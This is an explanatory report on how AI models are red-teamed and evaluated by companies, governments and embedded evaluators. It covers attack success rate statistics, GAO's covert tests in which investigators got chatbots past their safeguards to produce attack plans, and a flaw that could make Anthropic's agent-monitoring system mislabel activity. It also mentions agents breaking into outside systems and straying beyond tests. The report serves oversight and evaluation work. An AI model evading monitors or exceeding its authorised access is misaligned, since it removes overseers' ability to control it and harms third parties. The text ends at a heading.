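Permanent in-house red teams get to know a company's products and can examine parts that outsiders rarely reach. Microsoft's team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. In a video-processing product, the team found an outdated software component, unrelated to the AI model, that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it.

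The team also plays users who mean no harm. To look for gender bias in an image generator, it asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender. It requested each scene 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In other operations, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one.

Microsoft's red team finds faults and leaves the repairs to the product teams. For the Phi-3 language models, the two alternated through several rounds of attack and repair. The paper is good evidence of the variety of faults an experienced team can find, but it can't show how much the team missed because it doesn't compare the team's findings with those of outsiders.

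OpenAI recruits outside experts to suit the system being tested. For GPT-4 it prioritized fields such as natural science and computer security, while for the image generator DALL·E 3 it put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias. Government institutes also test models, under separate arrangements.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* explains that the results depend on which version the experts test. An early version without safeguards can reveal new abilities, but its faults may disappear before launch. A nearly finished version shows which risks remain. Only the released product has every protection, including enforcement of OpenAI's rules, but by then the public is already using it.

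Experts are especially useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to measure. Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice unprompted. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and an automated test for the fault. Because expert exercises take a lot of time and money, OpenAI often reuses the results. For DALL·E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more test requests modelled on the experts' own.

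Early access can also give experts an unfair advantage in their research or business, and what they discover could help criminals if it leaked. OpenAI expects that as models improve, fewer people will know enough to tell whether an answer is dangerous.

The best-known public red-teaming event is the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run it, counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with the models on 21 topics. One finding was that people could prompt biased answers without meaning to. No company's red team could easily match the number of participants or the variety of their approaches. But visitors to a hacker conference are not very representative of the public, and they had far less time with the models than a hired expert would have.

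**Automated tools.** Microsoft built PyRIT, a tool that can generate requests, send them to a system and score the replies. The company had too many products to test entirely by hand, and automation also lets its team repeat a request enough times to estimate how often the system fails. The team found that an AI judge works well for simple decisions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. The team still relies on specialists for medicine, computer security and CBRN.

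*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes an exercise run by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and other clients and so has an interest in showing that models need it. In September 2026 Scale put 1,849 human-written requests to six models, and an AI judge decided whether each reply was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44 per cent of requests. The closed models all stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent, or at most 18 requests each.

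Scale's wider scoring method rates the user's request separately from the model's reply. Graders rate the request before they see the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look malicious. A model can also fail by refusing legitimate requests, since most people who ask about computer security are students, developers or defenders. However, all 1,849 requests were single messages, and Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing models as agents that write and run code.

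| Who tests | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house specialists | Whole products, repeated rounds of attack and repair | They work for the company that wants to sell the product |
| Recruited experts | New kinds of harm, and answers that only a specialist can judge | High cost, and the risk of leaks |
| Public events | Many people with varied approaches | Little time, uneven skill and a self-selected crowd |
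| Automated tools | Known attacks, large numbers and repeat tests | Unreliable judgement in specialist fields |

A hired tester and a free automated tool would probably be enough for the shop. A developer worried about CBRN misuse needs experts, because neither the public nor an AI judge could reliably tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds alarming.

### What an attack success rate measures

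Automated exercises usually produce an attack success rate, which is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of attempts. If a chatbot gives 30 harmful responses in 1,000 attempts, the rate is 3 per cent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that there is often too little support for concluding that a chatbot with a rate of 3 per cent is safer than one with a rate of 6 per cent, because the two rates may measure different things.

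One difference is the number of tries. Many researchers count a request as a success if any of several tries works, so more tries raise the success rate, as they do in capability tests. If the tries are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Over 392 tries against the same system, it is 98 per cent.

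That number of tries comes from a real study, which reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new attack method and 31 per cent for an older one. For each request, the researchers selected the most promising of 392 responses from the new method but took only one response from the old method. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing two medical treatments by counting survivors after two years for one and after three years for the other.

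Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own check on the model Llama 2. Another study had reported that plain, undisguised requests succeeded 31 per cent of the time on a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed the settings and tried each request 50 times, they got 83 per cent. The best of 17 sophisticated methods in the earlier study had scored 88 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of the sophisticated methods may have come from repetition.

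Testers can't work out the success rate over many tries from the success rate for a single try. If one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the success rate is 1 per cent after one try at each request and still 1 per cent after 100. If every request instead has a 1 per cent chance of working on each try, the share that work at least once rises to about 63 per cent after 100 tries. To tell these cases apart, testers have to repeat each request and record its results separately.

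The choice of requests also affects the rate. One widely used set contains 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two, yet a model that helpfully answered all ten would look dangerous.

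The judge, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes too. The rate that testers should expect to measure is:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look much more harmful than the other. Suppose both systems give harmful replies half the time. On the first, the judge flags 76 per cent of harmful replies and 16 per cent of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 46 per cent. On the second, it flags 90 per cent of harmful replies and 30 per cent of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Researchers have noticed such differences in practice. For example, judges often mistook one safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake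 with other models.

Scale's figures avoid some of these problems, because all six models received the same requests and were assessed by the same judge. The gap between 44 per cent and under 1 per cent is probably too large for the judge's errors to explain, though they could easily produce a gap of two or three points.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses a different difficulty, which is that testing can miss rare failures. If 300 independent attempts produce no harmful response, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in 20. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful responses. More attempts would narrow the uncertainty about those requests, but would not show how the system responds to an approach that the testers never considered.

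None of this matters much if the purpose is to find and repair faults, since a single harmful response proves that a fault exists. To find out whether a repair worked, a company can compare the rates of harmful responses before and after it, if the requests, the number of tries and the definition of harm stay the same. The company should also recheck the judge, because the repair may have changed the style of the replies.

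### Criticisms and replies

Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed exercises and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found no clear agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. They accept that it may be useful when done in private, but argue that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They propose a set of questions for organisers to answer.

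The Japanese guide addresses much of this criticism within a company, because it requires a written scope, a definition of success and a report. It doesn't help outsiders, because it also tells companies to keep the report strictly confidential, with good reason, since the report describes attacks that work. But a company could safely publish which version it tested, who tested it, for how long and against which harms. OpenAI has published such details for several models, although it treats disclosure as optional.

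*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta) criticises testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it, including its users and the company that runs it. The paper recommends red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

Microsoft and the Japan AI Safety Institute already test whole systems, and the outdated video software shows why they should. Neither goes as far as the paper proposes, because both start from a system that somebody has already decided to build. The two criticisms also conflict. Feffer and Sinha object that red-teaming is too vague, and expanding its definition to include questioning a company's strategy and incentives would make it vaguer. Somebody should ask the shop's manager whether customers need a chatbot, but that question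 fits better in the first threat model, and red-teaming should be kept for attacks on something that exists.

Another objection, raised by Singh and colleagues in a report on red-teaming in the public interest from the research institute Data & Society, concerns whose harms the testers look for. The Japanese example shows how this problem can arise without bad intentions. When the team rated the importance of each kind of harm for the document chatbot, it rated fairness low and greyed it out in the planning spreadsheet, although the main guide tells teams to consider fairness in every exercise. That may have been reasonable for an internal tool, but employees who might face discrimination had no defined part in the decision. The guide has the team imagine its users and consult experts, but does not require it to ask the users themselves.

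Companies can reply that they already recruit varied testers. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English carried over to the other three surprisingly well. But all four languages are widely spoken, and the team doesn't assume the result would hold for languages with less written material. Translation also can't determine what counts as harmful in another culture. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs to do more to include the public's views on how models should behave. The shop could start by asking a few of its Polish-speaking customers what they would worry about, and then decide what to test.

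## Testing by governments and other outsiders

A company can recruit varied testers and still choose what they examine and how much to tell the public. Outside testers make some of those choices themselves, but the developer usually still decides whether they get access to the model. In 2026, the US and British arrangements for early access came into conflict.

### Why outsiders test and what they need

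Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives four reasons for a state to do this work. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, the public needs evaluations from a body accountable to it, and some national security tests require knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also have to understand the technology before they can regulate it well.

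Governments have their own interests, however, because they buy AI systems and want their own country's companies to succeed. Private testers such as METR cannot see classified information, but they can publish findings that a government would not welcome.

Both kinds of tester need enough time. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, which was enough for automated tasks, but a laboratory trial with people, like the one by Hong and colleagues, takes far longer.

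Testers also need deep enough access. Most have sent requests over the internet to a copy of the model, as GovAI explains, and some have had a version without the usual safety training. With this access they can test what a model can do, but not whether the developer's staff would notice one of their own AI agents doing damage, because that depends on internal systems the testers never see.

Testers need freedom to publish because a private finding helps only the developer, and not, for example, a hospital choosing between two models. Publishing everything could help attackers, so a sensible agreement lets the developer remove dangerous details but not unwelcome conclusions. Finally, testers need to know that they won't be sued or prosecuted for the work.

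### A government test from agreement to repair

In Britain, testing a model before release depends on the developer's consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers voluntarily agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. The following year, according to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get access to some models.

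Once a developer consents, the two sides must agree on which version the institute will test, for how long, which safeguards will be switched off and who will see the results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows what the testing can involve. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The two newer OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

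The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test measured capability. A developer can only respond to such a result by deciding how much protection the model needs.

Tests of safeguards show the developer what to fix. In 2025 the institute examined the protections against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the company supplied unreleased prototypes and turned off some protections so that the testers could concentrate on others. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its rules. OpenAI retained the decision on whether to release the products.

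Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This is good evidence that the tests find real faults, but it does not show how many the developers fixed before launch. The public usually has to learn that from the developers.

### Classified tests in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is a US civilian testing body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In June 2026, however, President Trump gave the security agencies the leading role in a new arrangement. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions NIST only as a body to consult and does not mention CAISI.

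The order gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for dealing with developers, which works roughly as follows:

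1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

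The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch may be much later. The tests cover only hacking, so a developer worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would need a separate arrangement.

The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. However, CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that wants government contracts and favourable regulation has good reason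 to comply with a request even when it is not required to.

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stresses that participation is voluntary for companies. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would score the tests or report the results. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

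One reason to keep some of this secret is that a hostile state would like to know what level of skill American officials consider dangerous. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to check either decision. The choice of trusted partners is also hard to check, because there were still no public criteria for it.

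The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are non-profit bodies that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would designate some of them to assess models, but government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the security agencies.

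These centres already have secure buildings and specialists, and restrictions on their outside work mean that they depend on the government for money rather than on AI companies. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies running the tests as an advantage. Those relationships help with speed, but they are less helpful when a centre has to tell an agency that its test is badly designed. Even so, a second group of specialists could catch errors that would otherwise be missed, and the remedy would not require the government to publish classified material.

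### Britain's institute has to ask

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot legally make a company share a model. This mattered in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute. According to a report relayed by Reuters in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners abroad. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

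The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is longer than METR had for its whole test of Claude Opus 5.5, so an interruption that long could make the institute miss its only chance to examine a model before launch.

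In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the institute's lack of statutory access to models among the gaps it wants the government to close. It listed the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims separately. The distinction is useful because a law could let officials examine a model without requiring anyone to check what its developer tells the public. Another gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release, so a government tester who found a serious danger could warn the company and ministers, but nobody could make the company wait.

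The committee doubts that any single measure would be enough. It suggests combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

A British access law would be hard to enforce because most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but an American company might then face contradictory demands from two governments, as one nearly did in September. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention, which Britain could pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

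Ministers have not committed to a position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, Narayan (2026) described the institute's job as building evidence to inform government decisions, and said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI, said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not say which it preferred.

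Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access in any case. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. Other countries' institutes already use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect, which could become a common standard. Their plan would increase the number of competent testers, and a buyer such as a hospital could hire one to examine a product already on sale, but it would not give testers access to a developer's products before launch.

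### Evaluators inside the company

Some outside testers have now worked in AI developers' offices. GovAI calls it "embedded assessment" when independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Banks and nuclear power stations have had on-site inspectors for decades.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. One flaw could cause the system to mislabel internal agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot it. Testers sending requests to the model from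 outside would not have seen the monitoring system.

The next assessment came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Being on site helped them question staff about the records and ask for more complete ones, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable.

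Company leaders have since promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These are public statements, and their value will depend on the terms. GovAI sets out seven questions for a developer and its evaluators to settle, and gives its own answers.

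| Question | Options | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
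| When do they come? | At the developer's choice, at intervals, after particular events or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
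| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body; government if they fail to act |

The recommendation on access includes a useful default that evaluators would get whatever they ask for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. With this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why the investigators could not query the model.

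Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator working on site may overhear plans that are unrelated to the assessment and valuable to competitors. GovAI suggests company-managed devices, supervision, limits on what evaluators take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Some of these precautions make the evaluator's work harder. For example, staff may say less to an evaluator when a company escort is present.

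The waiting period protects the developer's secrets, but the public worries more that evaluators who hope for a job at the company will go easy on it. An American banking rule that GovAI cites addresses this concern more directly. For a year, certain senior examiners may not accept paid work from a bank they have supervised. An equivalent rule for AI evaluators would limit their job options, because the developers they assess are among the most likely employers for people with their skills.

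The other main threat to independence is developers' control over publication. GovAI wants developers to see a report in advance and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether a removal affects the conclusions. But it also mentions, as a possible protection for developers, exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Companies could withdraw after seeing bad findings, leaving the public to read mostly good ones.

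Even with strong terms, evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited back. Few organisations can do this work, and METR took part in both of the assessments so far. Continuous assessment would demand much more of these organisations and could draw staff away from pre-release testing. It would also make evaluators more like internal auditors, who know a company well but have to keep working with it.

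### Rules and pledges on outside testing

Voluntary safety frameworks commit developers to very little outside testing. According to GovAI, Anthropic's allows for external tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". The EU's Code of Practice is firmer, requiring companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" of systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own. The two main exceptions are when a company can show that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when it has searched early but found no suitable evaluators. The second exception could be important because evaluators are scarce.

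Illinois's law SB 315 instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. This audit can supplement tests of the model but not replace them.

International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web, so a company could keep that promise without changing what it already does.

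### Legal protection for testers

An evaluator with a contract can negotiate protection before starting, but the contract can't remove every danger because courts can order people to hand over documents. A US federal court, for example, made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. GovAI warns that voluntary assessments could therefore expose conscientious developers to lawsuits while protecting those that never allow an assessment. It suggests that evaluators promise to warn the developer of any demand for documents, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

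Researchers without a contract are more exposed to bans and lawsuits. Someone who probes a chatbot for dangerous answers may break its terms of use and lose their account, even if they intend to report what they find. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue or ban people for good-faith safety research. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy isn't law and doesn't stop companies from suing. It also may not protect someone testing for racist answers, since that has little to do with computer security.

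Executive Order 14409 makes the limits of a tester's permission more important. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally, and its Federal Register text contains no exception for testers. Testing with the system owner's permission is not illegal access, so a tester's main protection is to get that permission in writing. That permission covers only the owner's systems, which is a problem because agents can stray beyond a test, as the AI Security Institute's agents did in 2026.

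Some tests may be illegal even with the developer's permission. Making a sexual image of a child, including a computer-generated one, is a crime in Britain, so a tester who got a model to produce one might commit an offence. Developers therefore had a strong legal reason not to look for the problem before release. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out these tests under strict conditions. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

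## How results are validated and release is decided

A tester's finding can turn out to be a fluke, a misreading or information available in any public library. Before a finding can delay a release, somebody has to check it, and somebody with authority has to decide what to do about it. The checking is mostly technical, while the decision also depends on who hears about the finding and how a delay would affect them.

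### Turning a finding into evidence

Suppose the household-goods shop's hired tester gets the chatbot to promise a refund that the shop does not owe. A colleague should first try to reproduce the failure by making the same request in new conversations, with the same version and settings. If the chatbot promises the refund in 6 of 20 conversations, the failure is repeatable, and the shop can estimate its rate at roughly 30 per cent.

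Someone other than the tester should then score the replies, because a person who has spent all day hunting for failures may see too many. Two people who score separately can also show whether the shop has defined a bad reply clearly, although simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose each scorer calls 90 per cent of the replies harmless, and they agree on 90 per cent of them. Two people with those habits would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to measure the agreement beyond chance:

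kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The shop should probably rewrite its definition before relying on the count.

The finding also needs a baseline. If new telephone staff promise the same refund 10 per cent of the time, the chatbot's rate of 30 per cent is only 20 percentage points worse than the alternative. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the internet-only group was the baseline.

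The shop should decide how serious each kind of failure is before anyone starts testing. For example, it might decide not to launch if any reply costs it money or reveals an address. Otherwise, the manager who wants the chatbot running before Christmas can decide after seeing the results that giving refunds the shop doesn't owe is a minor problem.

After a repair, the tester repeats the test. If 20 new conversations produce no false promise, the repair almost certainly lowered the failure rate, since a chatbot that still failed 30 per cent of the time would pass all 20 less than once in a thousand tries. But one that failed 10 per cent of the time would pass all 20 about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20), so the fault may still be there. The tester should also reword the request and check that customers who are owed a refund can still get one.

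### The covert tests of spring 2026

In November 2026 news organisations reported that four leading chatbots had produced plans for attacks in the United States. The original report is *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which Senator Maggie Hassan requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. GAO ran the tests in spring 2026, finished the report on 16 October and published it on 18 November.

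The investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios: an attack with explosives intended to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned each of the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to one scenario. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

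GAO published the names of the platforms, the scenarios, an outline of its method and letters from the four companies. In the results, it replaced the platforms' names with letters of the alphabet, so readers cannot tell which platform produced which result. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that GAO withheld specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, but shared its findings with companies that asked.

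Withholding the plans was plainly right, though it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Google replied that the tests used earlier models.

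The tests are weakest on reproduction, because the investigators tested each platform only once. One success is little evidence of how often safeguards fail, since a platform whose safeguards failed in only one session out of 20 could have produced the same result. The tests also cannot be used to rank the platforms, because the investigators used one scenario for two of them and a different scenario for the other two.

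GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most red teams check theirs. Its investigators visited sites, did their own research and consulted specialists, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. In two cases they found errors about the surroundings, which an AI judge reading only the text could easily have missed. However, the published results are mostly yes-or-no answers, so a plan with mistakes gets the same result as one without.

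GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information was not new, but the platforms combined it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. That would help an attacker considerably, but GAO's outline of its method includes no comparison group of people planning without a chatbot, so the time saved is an estimate.

All four companies told GAO they had improved their models or safeguards since the spring. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans hearings on AI risks in January 2027. The senators would learn more from several runs of the same requests on the current models than from the spring results or the companies' assurances.

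### Building a safety case

A developer about to release a model may have hundreds of findings, some reassuring and some not. A safety case organises them under the overall claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each depends on evidence that somebody can inspect. If a test later proves faulty, a reader can trace which conclusions depended on it.

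*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model will behave well even though it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that a trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe. Developers rely mainly on the first two arguments to address misuse by people.

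To argue, for example, that a model could not give a novice with a science degree enough help to make a known biological weapon, a developer has to support four claims: that its threat model includes the main routes to the weapon, that its tests examine the points where novices get stuck, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that the results are far enough below the threshold to allow for better tools and techniques that users may discover before the next test. If any of these claims fails, a low score does not show that the model is safe.

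A developer can no longer make this argument once it treats its model as capable of giving that help, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 5.5. It then has to show that its safeguards would stop the novice. The safeguards must cover every way of reaching the model, including staff accounts, special access for approved customers and theft of the weights. The developer also needs evidence of how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, how soon staff would notice and how quickly they could fix the weakness.

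*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. A red team estimates how much effort an attacker needs to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much risk remains. It keeps updating the estimate after release so that it can respond to newly discovered weaknesses before the risk grows too large.

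In simplified form, the remaining risk is the estimate from threat modelling with one more term, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards:

extra harm per year = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × extra chance of success for those that do × harm per success

The developer has to estimate the second and third terms for the same people. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, of whom 950 are novices and 50 are skilled. A filter that stops every novice and none of the skilled people blocks 95 per cent of them, but if the skilled people account for nearly all the danger, nearly all of it remains. A developer who multiplied one group's blocking rate by another group's uplift figure would miss this.

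The capability tests and the safeguard tests also have to match the product on sale. Safeguards are often tested later than capabilities, and if the developer improves the model in between, safeguards that were adequate for the earlier version may be too weak.

Other industries have learned that a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case did so carelessly, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already announced a launch date has an incentive to make the same assumption about its model. A reviewer whose job is to argue against release would help, provided the person who decides has to answer the objections.

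### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve published safety frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for release only. These conditions work only if someone has both the information and the authority to invoke them, and companies differ in who receives the evidence for release decisions.

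The table compares three companies' frameworks. OpenAI's version dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic's entry combines the decision procedure in version 2.2, from 2025, with the approval rule in version 3.4, in force since July 2026.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
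| Anthropic | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards, with comments from other experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before release; both must approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate corporate governance function" | No separate body with a right to overrule |

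At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers two reports. One covers what the model can do, and the other lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can ask for more evidence or recommend against release, but the chief executive can overrule it. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

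Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, shares the decision with the chief executive. The officer is less independent, though, if the chief executive can replace them. The trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, is further from the daily pressure to launch, but it depends on the company's staff for information.

Of the three companies' frameworks, only Google DeepMind's bases the release decision on a formal safety case. When a model reaches one of the company's thresholds, the governance function must find the case adequate before general release. In 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. An earlier version of the framework named several internal councils that could approve the company's response to a threshold. The newer wording makes it harder for outsiders to know who would be answerable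 for a bad decision.

At all three companies, the people who first assess the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model. The boards offer a real check on severe risks, but they will rarely hear about routine updates, and these frameworks concern catastrophic harm. An update OpenAI released in April 2025 caused more ordinary problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

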